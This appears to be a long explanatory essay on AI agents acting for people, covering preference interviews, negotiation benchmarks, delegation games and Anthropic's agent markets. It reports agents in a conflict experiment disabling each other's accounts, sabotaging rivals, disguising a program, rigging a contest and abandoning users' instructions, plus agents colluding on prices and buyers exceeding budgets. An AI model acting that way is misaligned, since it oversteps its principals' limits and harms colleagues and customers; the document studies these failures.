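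Abe and colleagues also ran the system without the interviews. The error was then 0.552, no longer significantly better than 0.561. They conclude that the interview plays a crucial role, which seems too strong, because in their results 35 questions reduced the error by 0.003 points on a five-point scale and most of the accuracy came from the ratings. An agent that already has a few hundred examples of what somebody likes may gain little by asking. The Saturday agent has far fewer rated Saturdays, so an interview could help it more.

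The system also predicted a person's ratings better than other people did. Each participant studied 255 of another person's ratings, along with notes from that person's interview, then predicted the remaining 45. Their predictions were worse than those of every other method, and their errors leaned toward their own tastes.

The system even came closer to people's original ratings than the same people did when they rated the photographs again more than two weeks later. This may be mostly a statistical effect, rather than evidence that the system can judge people's tastes better than they can. If a person's ratings vary randomly around a steady taste, two of their ratings will differ from each other, on average, by about 1.4 times as much as each differs from the steady value. A predictor that had learned only the steady value would therefore tend to be closer to the original rating than the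 person's second rating was.

### What a negotiating agent needs to know

An agent that deals with others on someone's behalf needs to know more than that person's likes and dislikes. In *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) asked ten people to imagine that an agent was selling a used Nikon camera for them online. The researchers had already run more than 30 simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers. Although the prompts covered the goal, price limits, shipping rules and when to involve the owner, the agents failed in six recurring ways. Some sellers stayed within their limits but bargained badly, while others accepted slightly less than the minimum price. Others agreed to a phone call or to shipping the camera when the rules called for a meeting in person.

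Each participant read six transcripts, one for each kind of failure, and said aloud what the agent should have done. Goyal and colleagues sorted the comments into six subjects that an owner and an agent have to agree on. The last column of the table shows how each subject applies to the Saturday.

| Subject | In the camera sale | On the Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Scratches, warranty, where the seller can meet | Who is free, what each friend can spend |
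| Freedom to act | Whether to accept just under the minimum price | Whether to go $5 over the budget |
| Strategy | Whether to lower the price over time | Whether to suggest the favourite plan first |
| Reputation | Politeness, prompt replies, keeping agreements | Not pestering friends or cancelling on them |
| Ethics | Whether to say that the seller is an AI | Whether to tell friends that an agent is writing |
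| Contact with the owner | When to report, and with how much background | Whether to check before paying a deposit |

People disagreed about many of these. One participant called selling below the minimum price unacceptable, while another thought negotiation was more flexible. Most wanted the agent to disclose that it was an AI, but two worried that buyers would then look for ways to exploit it. An agent therefore can't fill in these parts of a brief by assuming that its user wants what most people want. The answers also depend on the task. One participant wanted to follow every conversation about selling a house but would leave most decisions about a camera to the agent.

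Every participant found it hard to anticipate every situation that might come up. They wanted the agent to propose limits and defaults that they could adjust. This supports showing the principal a draft in the last step of the interview, since a person may find it easier to recognise a bad rule than to write a good one. Some matters will still come up only during a task, and the agent will then have to decide whether to interrupt her.

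The study had only ten participants, all of whom worked at a technology organisation in the United States. They had all been disappointed by an online sale and were reading transcripts of failures, so they may have wanted more control than most sellers would. No camera was actually sold. The six subjects make a useful checklist, but the study doesn't show that a brief covering all of them gets a better price.

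### Choices compared with written instructions

So far the agent has mostly relied on what people say. Ellis and Huang tested whether it would do better by looking at what people choose. They recruited adults in the United States online between February and April 2026, and 296 finished. They excluded 6 whose prompts gave no information about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into their prompts, which left 267.

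Each subject first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Two of the choices were easy, for example because one lottery was better in every respect. Five were hard, because the lotteries had similar average payouts and there was no obvious shortcut. The other six tested for a well-known inconsistency, described below. The subject then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They could see their 13 choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they decided whether the agent should receive their choices or their instructions.

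In the second part, the subjects chose from 13 new pairs without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents. Two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, had to predict the new choices. One had seen only the subject's first 13 choices and the other only the written prompt. The subject's bonus could depend on either agent's decision, so subjects had a financial reason to write clearly.

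| What the agent knew about the subject | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The subject's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts was statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the individual subject already got 65% right from its general knowledge of how people choose (first row). Accuracy was 6 points higher than this with the prompt and 9 points higher with the choices. A standard economic model with an estimate of each subject's attitude to risk reached 75%, so the AI agent got no more out of the choices than a fairly simple formula did.

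Two choices were enough to match a written prompt if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistency. With two easy choices, the agent reached only 68%. The formula for information gain suggests this is because nearly everyone picks the same lottery in an easy pair, so the choice provides little information about the person.

The inconsistency is named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a person prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and many people switch to the larger prize. They should not switch under the standard theory, in which people maximise the average of a utility function. For subjects who never showed such patterns, prompts worked about as well as choices. Each additional pattern lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 points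 and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but not describe.

The average also hides large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of the subjects, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects were poor at telling which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% gave the agent the better source, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the source they expected to work at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. The principal's preference for explaining herself or letting the agent look through her old bookings may therefore be a better guide to her confidence than to which would work.

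### Why AI-written prompts did better

The subjects' prompts evidently guided the agent less well than their choices because people left information out, not because English is poorly suited to describing an attitude to risk. To test this, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each subject's 13 choices and the same instructions, and had it write the prompt. An agent working from Claude's prompts did significantly better than one working from the subjects' own, and about as well as one that saw the choices themselves.

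Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, more than six times the length of the subjects' prompts. The words "highest" and "chance" appeared five times as often in the subjects' prompts, while "expected" and "value" appeared seven times as often in Claude's. An instruction such as "go for the highest chance of winning" doesn't specify how much money to give up for a better chance, and most of the difficult pairs depended on that tradeoff. A description that compares average payouts gives at least some guidance on it.

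However, the AI's prompts were summaries of the subjects' choices, not the product of special insight into what they wanted. The quality of the summaries also depended on which model wrote them. Predictions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were only 71% accurate with its own prompts, but 74% accurate with Claude's. The other main results were similar with GPT-5.4.

An agent can produce a brief that its principal couldn't have written herself by watching some of her choices, describing the pattern in words, and asking her whether the description is right. For example, the shop owner could pick one stock order from each of ten pairs, then read that she seems to accept a 20% lower average profit to avoid any chance of losing more than $300. She may not have known this about herself, but she can say if it's wrong.

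If she keeps her own instructions alongside the choices, they may conflict. Ellis and Huang found that the two agents disagreed on roughly a quarter of the questions. When given both sources in those cases, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The brief should probably say which source to follow in a conflict, since otherwise the answer depends on the model.

### Why lotteries may not resemble fun

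Choosing between lotteries is quite similar to some of a shop owner's decisions, such as whether to stock a safe product line or a risky one, with both outcomes measured in dollars. Planning a fun Saturday differs in ways that could favour either interviews or choices.

Each lottery came with its prizes and probabilities, and subjects also saw summary figures such as the average payment. The agent had a record of exactly which options a subject had turned down, and had to apply the pattern to new pairs that closely resembled the old ones. By contrast, a record of someone's past Saturdays usually contains only what she did. If she went bowling three times last year, the record doesn't show whether she chose it over a concert or it was the only thing open, or how far the choice reflected what her friends wanted.

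In an interview, people can report recent events that their past behaviour would not reveal. The Saturday principal can say that she has slept badly all week, or that Tom has lost his job. The experiment could hardly test this advantage, because subjects choosing between lotteries have no relevant news to report. But a day out has many more attributes than a lottery, and people who struggle to describe their attitude to risk may find it even harder to describe how company, rest and travel fit together.

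The experiment also compared choices with prompts people wrote unaided. It included no interview, so it can't show whether good questions would have closed the gap as Claude's prompts did.

Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct when it matched what the subject chose. That standard is reasonable for lotteries, but choices are weaker evidence of what someone finds fun. Someone who stays home every Saturday and regrets it every Sunday has revealed a preference for staying home, in the economist's sense, and an agent that learned from her choices would plan more Saturdays at home. If she says she wants to go out more, that may be a better guide, or it may be what she thinks a sociable person should say. The paper raises both possibilities and leaves them for later research.

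### When taking part breeds too much trust

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that correcting the brief is the safeguard it is supposed to be. Twelve people in Britain helped build agents that would represent their views on household energy, such as when to charge an electric car. They first filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and circumstances, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of each person. In a video interview of about an hour, they corrected and added to the description. One participant wanted the agent to know that she would rather be cold and have beautiful windows.

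The participants then answered three test scenarios and compared their answers with their agent's. If the answers differed substantially, the system used the participant's comments to revise the description and ran the test again. Later, the participants answered a survey with five new scenarios, and their agents answered the same questions separately.

In that survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The agents' answers to the new scenarios matched some participants' answers closely and others' hardly at all. The agents did best where most people agreed with each other, so the personal descriptions contributed little to their success there. Compared with the participants, the agents chose "strong" answers more often and resembled each other much more. They never took a neutral position, though some participants did. In one scenario,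 the plan was to slow car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan and the person opposed it, often because they might need the car in a hurry.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had watched the agent improve until it agreed with them, and they didn't see how its answers compared with theirs on the new scenarios. People also tend to accept general statements as personal descriptions, as they do with horoscopes, and to value things they have helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it. One who had opposed automatic control of his appliances decided, after reading the agent's answer, that he objected only to control by outsiders. He may have discovered what he thought, or the agent may have talked him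 into it, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

These results come from twelve people and one AI model, and one researcher coded the interviews. The agents represented individuals, although heating and tariffs affect whole households. Few people have firm opinions on energy policy, so a participant's answers in the final survey are not a fixed standard for judging the agent. Some of the mismatch may come from people answering differently on different days. Every participant helped build an agent, so there is no comparison group to show whether helping caused the trust. People might have been just as satisfied with a flattering description they hadn't helped write.

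Even so, the mismatch between satisfaction and accuracy is a good reason not to treat a principal's approval of her brief as proof that it works. As in the lottery experiment, the agent could keep a few choices out of the interview to test the brief. After she approves it, the agent would show her new pairs of Saturdays, predict which one she would pick from each pair, let her pick, and show her how often it was right. With only five pairs, an agent guessing at random would get at least four right about 19% of the time, so a good score would be only weak evidence that the brief works. A wrong prediction would still be useful, because she could explain what the brief had missed.

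## How tradeoffs arise when agents negotiate with each other

A brief that predicts most of a person's choices can still have a gap, and the gap may do no harm while the agent acts alone. Suppose the Saturday principal, Ana, dislikes noise, but this never came up in her interview. Her agent, choosing between a noodle bar and a club for the evening, books the noodle bar because it is cheaper and closer, and Ana gets a quiet evening by accident.

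Suppose her friend Ben has an agent too, and Ben prefers the club. An agent most easily concedes what its instructions leave out, so Ana's agent will accept a noisy evening in return for very little.

### The Nash bargaining solution

What the agents agree on depends partly on what each side would get if the negotiation ended without agreement, which is called its no-deal value. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what two able bargainers would settle on. Among the options that leave neither party worse off than no deal, they choose the one that maximises

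*(Ana's value − her no-deal value) × (Ben's value − his no-deal value)*

Multiplying the gains favours balanced agreements. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 7 and 1, which also total 8, have a product of 7.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never selects an option when both parties prefer another, and it treats parties in identical positions alike. Removing an option the parties would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The outcome also does not depend on the units of either party's utility function, so Ben's agent gains nothing by doubling all of Ben's numbers. Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery between options, but that would not change the choice here.

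If the friends can't agree, they both stay home, which is worth 3 to each of them. Ben's brief is accurate, but Ana's leaves out the noise.

| | Ana's brief | Ana's true value | Ben's value | Product using her brief | Product using her true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle bar | 7 | 9 | 5 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Club | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Ruled out, since 2 is below 3 |

Acting alone, Ana's agent picks the noodle bar, because 7 is more than 6. When the agents negotiate, they pick the club, because 15 is more than 8. Ana would rather have stayed at home. A negotiator can usually avoid a deal like this by walking away, but Ana's agent scored the club at 6 and walking away at 3, so it accepted the deal.

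Negotiating also means that smaller errors in the brief can change the outcome. The brief overrates the club by 4 points. An agent acting alone would still book the noodle bar with any error below 5 points, since the club would score below 7. In the negotiation, the noodle bar wins only if the brief gives the club less than 4.6, so any error above 2.6 points sends Ana to the club.

Some omissions are less dangerous. If Ben disliked noise too and valued the club at only 4, the products would be 8 and 3, and the agents would choose the noodle bar. An omission matters most when the other side wants the opposite of what was left out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives, an agent had to optimise very hard to push every omitted attribute to its floor. Ana can end up somewhere noisy without her agent optimising hard, because Ben's agent is bargaining for the club.

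A better alternative would have helped Ana even if her brief hadn't mentioned noise. Suppose a film at home is worth 5.5 to her, and her brief includes it. The products are then 3 for the noodle bar and 2.5 for the club, so the agents choose the noodle bar. Telling the agent what she would do if the plan fell through may be easier for her than listing everything she dislikes about clubs.

Language models negotiate by exchanging messages and probably don't calculate these products. The rule also assumes that both sides know the relevant values and bargain equally well. It works best as a standard for comparison, and many agents fall well short of it.

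### Delegation games

Ana's evening went wrong even though both agents followed their briefs and easily reached a deal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to describe this kind of failure. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Control means that an agent acts as its principal would want, and cooperation means that the agents work well together. Either can fail because of poor alignment or poor capability.

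| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Does the agent rank outcomes as its principal does? | Does it choose well, given what the other agents do? |
| Cooperation | Do the agents want similar outcomes? | Can they reach a good joint outcome despite their differences? |

Their main example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Both cars score routes by speed and comfort and lose points if they end up on the same road. Sourbut and colleagues give these scores, with the first car or passenger listed first:

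| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the cars learned to cooperate, they would split up and raise their combined score from 6 to 8. But that score would be the same whichever car took the beachfront, so the passengers might get 4 and 6 or only 3 and 3. Correcting the first car's objective works better in this case. Its passenger likes the beach, so the car would take the beachfront, and the passengers would get 4 and 6 without any coordination.

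Sourbut and colleagues also define a score for each kind of success. For the alignment of one agent with its principal, they adjust both sets of values so that differences in units disappear, then calculate

*alignment = 1 − ½ × distance between the two sets of values*

An agent has an alignment score of 1 if its preferences exactly match its principal's, and 0 if they are the opposite. Ana's true values for the noodle bar, the club and no deal are 9, 2 and 3. Shifting them to average zero and scaling them so that their squares sum to 1 gives 0.81, −0.50 and −0.31. The values in her brief are 7, 6 and 3, which become 0.57, 0.23 and −0.79 after the same steps. The distance between the two sets is about 0.90, so her agent's alignment score is about 0.55, while Ben's agent scores 1.

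Together, the agents chose the best option according to their briefs, which gave the club a combined value of 14 and the noodle bar 12. But the principals' true values add up to 14 for the noodle bar and 10 for the club. Better negotiators with the same briefs would have picked the club even more reliably.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best possible. In simplified form,

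*loss ≤ misalignment + r × (mistakes + failure to cooperate) + remainder*

The misalignment term is zero when every agent has its principal's preferences. The mistakes term is the welfare lost when agents respond badly to each other. The next term is how much of the gap between selfish play and the best joint outcome the agents fail to close. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. The remainder can be zero if this conversion is the same for everyone or if the agents all want the same thing.

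A principal can't make up for a failure of cooperation by controlling her own agent better. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, self-interested agents can end up close to the worst possible joint outcome. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in practice. Agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate, flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

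Perfect alignment and capability guarantee that no principal could do better without another doing worse, but they don't guarantee the highest total. Agents that maximise the sum of their scores will favour Ben if his brief uses a scale of 0 to 100 and Ana's uses 0 to 10. Maximising the Nash product avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the units.

Sourbut and colleagues checked the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. Raising any one of the four scores while holding the others at 0.9 increased the principals' welfare. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. They also found alignment easier to estimate from observed play, because measuring capability requires comparing what agents achieved with outcomes that may never have occurred. The model leaves out anything the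 principals do themselves, such as Ana sending Ben a message about the noise.

### Agents with assigned goals

In a market such as Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents act on people's real wishes, a bad result could come from poor instructions or poor bargaining. Researchers can separate the two by assigning the goal themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) uses this method to compare people, language models and Bayesian agents, which follow a statistical model. All were assigned identical preferences, and the human participants received their gains from trade in dollars, which gave them a reason to adopt the assigned goal.

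In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over the prices of real products. Every buyer agent tried to get the lowest price, and every seller agent tried to make the most profit. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. They cite earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues for the idea that negotiations between agents have their own dynamics, so they put an agent on each side and paired every model with every other and with itself.

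The researchers collected 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and property, and used 50 of them. The agents negotiated over each product at five budget levels, for up to 30 rounds. For a product with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. At $560, the agents should not make a deal, since any price the buyer can afford would lose the seller money.

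OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. When selling, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much. But o3 closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but lost much of the benefit by failing to close deals. An owner who judged a selling agent only by its profit rate could therefore choose the wrong one.

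The choice of seller model affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer model. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models generally got better prices in both roles.

Some agents also broke explicit instructions. Buyers sometimes went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyers with large budgets also gave in more readily, although their instructions still told them to get the lowest possible price. Budget limits explain part of the difference in discounts, because a buyer with $850 can't agree to pay $950 without going over budget. Still, when a principal writes "up to $1,200" as a limit, the agent may treat it as permission to spend the money.

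### Giving an agent the full utility function

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing how agents negotiate when they know exactly what their users want. In one of its two settings, an assistant agent receives a meeting request and knows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much its user likes each time slot. The other agent has the reverse preferences. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the other agent's first request always conflicts with something already scheduled. In the other setting, a buyer agent haggles over the price of a product and knows the most its user would pay.

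The main measure, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent obtains for its user:

*outcome optimality = (user's value − value of worst acceptable deal) ÷ (value of best acceptable deal − value of worst acceptable deal)*

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60. For the buyer, a price of $60 scores 1 and $100 scores 0. The Nash solution is $80, where each side gains $20 and the score is 0.5. Two equally good negotiators in equivalent positions should therefore average about 0.5, and a score near 1 would mean the seller had bargained badly.

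Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against Gemini 3 Flash as the opponent. The agents completed nearly every task, but they all scored at or near 0 in the product sales, which would mean paying close to $100 in the example. They scored higher on the calendar tasks but still averaged below 0.5.

A second measure, due diligence, compares each of the agent's steps with what a simple competent procedure would do, such as checking the available information and opening with the user's favourite option. In the sales tasks, GPT-4.1 scored poorly on both measures 95% of the time. In roughly 90% of tasks, the other three models followed a reasonable procedure but still got a bad price.

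Gemini 3 Flash did badly as a buyer even against another copy of itself, so a stronger opponent can't be the whole explanation. The seller always made the first offer and set it above the buyer's limit. A buyer with a $100 limit that argued the price down from $130 to $99 would have negotiated hard and gained its user $1. The seller's advantage may come partly from the design of the test, although the effect resembles Zhu and colleagues' finding that sellers matter more.

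*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) offers another explanation. Openness, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus make a good general assistant, but in a negotiation they can lead an agent to disclose information too early, concede too much and prefer a bad agreement to none. To counter these habits, the paper proposes training small models on six kinds of bargaining and scheduling tasks. A complete brief would not fix the habits, because an agent this eager to agree can give up even the things its brief lists as important to the principal.

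When Microsoft told the agents to consult every source and advocate for the best possible outcome, GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.21 for calendars and 0.12 for sales, but GPT-4.1's scores barely changed. Opponents that tried to manipulate the agents lowered most models' calendar scores substantially. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents rarely refused to deal with these opponents over a meeting, though they refused more often in a sale.

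### Who writes the prompt

Those instructions came from researchers, whereas Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), had ordinary participants write the instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. They then compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The paper reports that outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, even though the use of similar AI models might be expected to make outcomes more alike.

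The researchers also matched agents with different opponents. An agent's results depended systematically on who had written its instructions, which mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

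According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, participants bargained over cars. The buyer's gain was the difference between the price and the top of the range in the Blue Book, a US guide to car values. In the notes, bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good prompts explain the negotiating strategy and the overall goal.

A brief can therefore be hard to write even when the goal is measurable. A car buyer who writes "don't pay more than $18,000" has told her agent when to refuse, but not how much effort saving $500 is worth or when to treat a seller's silence as a warning sign. Many of the prompts in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment had a similar gap. Zhu and colleagues' buyers show what can happen when a price limit is the most specific number in the brief.

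Ana can use the same distinction to work out what went wrong with her Saturday. If the plan scores badly on her own brief, her agent probably negotiated poorly or had few good options. If it scores well but she hates it, the brief needs correcting. In her case, the club scored 6, twice the value of staying at home.

With more than two friends, her agent may also have to speak up against a majority. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. The agents in each group had a common goal, so bargaining didn't cause the errors. Even if Ana's brief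 mentions noise, her agent may fail to press the point once the others have agreed on the club.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

The friends' agents can at least look for an evening that suits everyone, but sometimes the principals' instructions can't all be carried out. Anthropic created such a conflict by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of Python server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each Claude model they tested.

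All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents' work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as another agent's so that the other agent's defences would not target it.

Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted and agreed to a truce, often apologising, removing their malicious code and asking a human to intervene. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

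The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterward, so greater capability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful. Anthropic warns that a more capable model can take forceful action more quickly. This fits the delegation-game theory, in which an agent's skill at pursuing its own goal is separate from a group's skill at cooperating.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran the software best. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, handed over the software and abandoned their users' instructions.

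### Whether yielding betrays the principal

Taken literally, the losing agents failed their users. But the users could not all have what they asked for, so the fairer comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had yielded. Suppose each user values software in their own language at 10, working software in another language at 4, and a server that three agents keep breaking at 0. A fair contest gives each user an average of

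*(10 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 6*

The contest also does well by Nash's standard. Its product is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, compared with 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 for letting one agent win and 0 for an endless fight. But the agents can hold a contest only if the losers keep their word. An agent that would never give up its instructions could not agree to one, and its user would be worse off.

This argument depends on the 4. A user may have asked for TypeScript because nobody on their team can maintain Rust, in which case fast Rust software might be worth nothing to them. The contest measured performance and left out that reason, much as Ana's brief left out noise. The contest may also have been unfair, because if Rust was almost certain to win, the other agents gave up their instructions for almost no chance of winning.

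In Anthropic's example, the request "buy me new shoes" carries implied limits on size and budget. Someone who orders a software rewrite presumably also wants a working server and does not want an agent to attack colleagues' accounts, so an agent that stops fighting is probably following its user's wishes more closely than one that continues. Permanently handing over the software is harder to justify, because the instructions did not authorize the agent to settle the dispute that way. A truce that leaves the choice to the users avoids this problem but takes more of their time.

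The experiment can't show whether any user would have felt betrayed, because researchers assigned the instructions and no user had their own reasons for giving them. Likewise, the negotiation studies with assigned goals can measure how much of a goal an agent achieves, but not whether a real person would have wanted it pursued that far.

Ana might not want her agent to win every negotiation with Ben. Microsoft acknowledges that its benchmark ignores relationships and that compromise is sometimes the right outcome. If Ana cares whether Ben enjoys himself, her brief should include that as another attribute. Otherwise her agent would be too unwilling to compromise, and if it negotiated well, it could get her the noodle bar every week until Ben stopped coming.

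Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the negotiation. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. A delegation game would not include the harm to customers, because it measures only the principals' welfare.

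It is also unclear why Mythos 5 yields so readily. The LessWrong post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* asks whether the behaviour emerged by itself or Anthropic trained the model to cooperate. If Anthropic trained it, the company has already influenced how much of a user's goal the agent will give up for peace, and the user may not know.

Unlike the losing agents, which could have told their users what they had conceded, Ana's agent can't detect that it conceded anything important. It would report that it had found an evening worth 6 to her and 8 to Ben, and she would learn about the noise only when she arrived.

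## Two markets in which agents traded for real people

Ana is a made-up principal, and in the studies that assigned goals, the agents' agreements had no consequences for anyone. Anthropic has run two markets with real owners and real goods. In Project Deal, agents bought and sold belongings for employees, and in Project Swap, they exchanged books. Both markets began with a short interview and ended with people taking something home, so we can look for the stage at which an agent failed its principal.

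### From the interview to 186 deals

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. After the trading, it paid each person the budget as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude had interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should behave.

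The agents traded in the company's Slack, a messaging program. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no bidding system to follow, so they found each other and haggled in ordinary language. The owners couldn't intervene, though Anthropic says it doesn't think real agents should work this way.

The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real and determined who exchanged what. Participants answered a survey before learning which run was real and that the models had differed.

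In the real run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The deals totaled just over $4,000, and each person averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Across all four runs, the median price was $12.00 and the mean was $20.05. When Anthropic asked, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

### What a stronger model was worth

Because the same people took part in every run, Anthropic could compare how each person did with each model. In the mixed runs, Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users. Forty-four items sold in both of those runs, once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

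Anthropic estimated from the 161 items that sold at least twice that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45 per item. At those rates, a person with the average number of sales and purchases would end up about $14 worse off with Haiku than with Opus, on a budget of $100.

That $14 goes to colleagues, though, so the group as a whole is no poorer. A missed deal does lose value for the group. If a lamp is worth $5 to its owner and $15 to somebody else, selling it at any price in between creates $10 of value. The two missing deals could therefore matter more than the prices, unless other agents made those deals instead. The evidence is less clear for individual items, which were 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, a difference just short of statistical significance.

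The price estimates may also be a little high because, as Anthropic points out, the completed deals were not a random sample and Opus agents may have found better opportunities in the first place. Items averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, but those averages cover different goods. For the same item, the estimated extra cost of buying through Haiku is less than half that gap.

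### Why few people minded

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic infers that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

The ratings only weakly support that. Most people would accept a range of prices as fair, so a person isn't mistaken to call a $20 deal fair when a better agent would have saved her $2.45. The two ends of the scale also stand for unfairness in opposite directions, so an average close to 4 could include many lopsided deals.

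A better test comes from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. They saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and ranked the results without knowing about the models. Seventeen ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to favour Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. People may have had no preference, or a moderate one that a sample of 28 is too small to detect.

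Some of the 11 may also have been right. If Haiku found a participant the desk lamp she wanted and overpaid by $3, while Opus got an excellent price on something she didn't much care about, she has good reason to prefer Haiku's run. Her ranking reflects both what the agents bought and how well they bargained, but the prices measure only the bargaining.

### Hard bargaining on request

Some participants wanted a tough negotiator. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. To see whether this helped, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out everyone who had asked for aggressive tactics.

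Items from sellers who asked for aggression were no more likely to sell, within the margin of error. Those that sold went for roughly $6 more, but their owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher in the interview. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, about $1 of the difference remained, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggression paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance.

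Higher asking prices in the brief tended to go with higher sale prices, and a tougher tone made little difference. This doesn't prove that naming a high price works, because participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for more may have owned better things.

### What the odd cases show about briefs

The agent that bought a man a second copy of his own snowboard judged his taste very well but had no information about what he already owned. A second snowboard is worth much less to him than the first, much as karaoke adds little to an evening that already includes bowling. Better bargaining would only have lowered the price of the wrong purchase. A brief that lists what somebody likes therefore also needs to cover what they already have.

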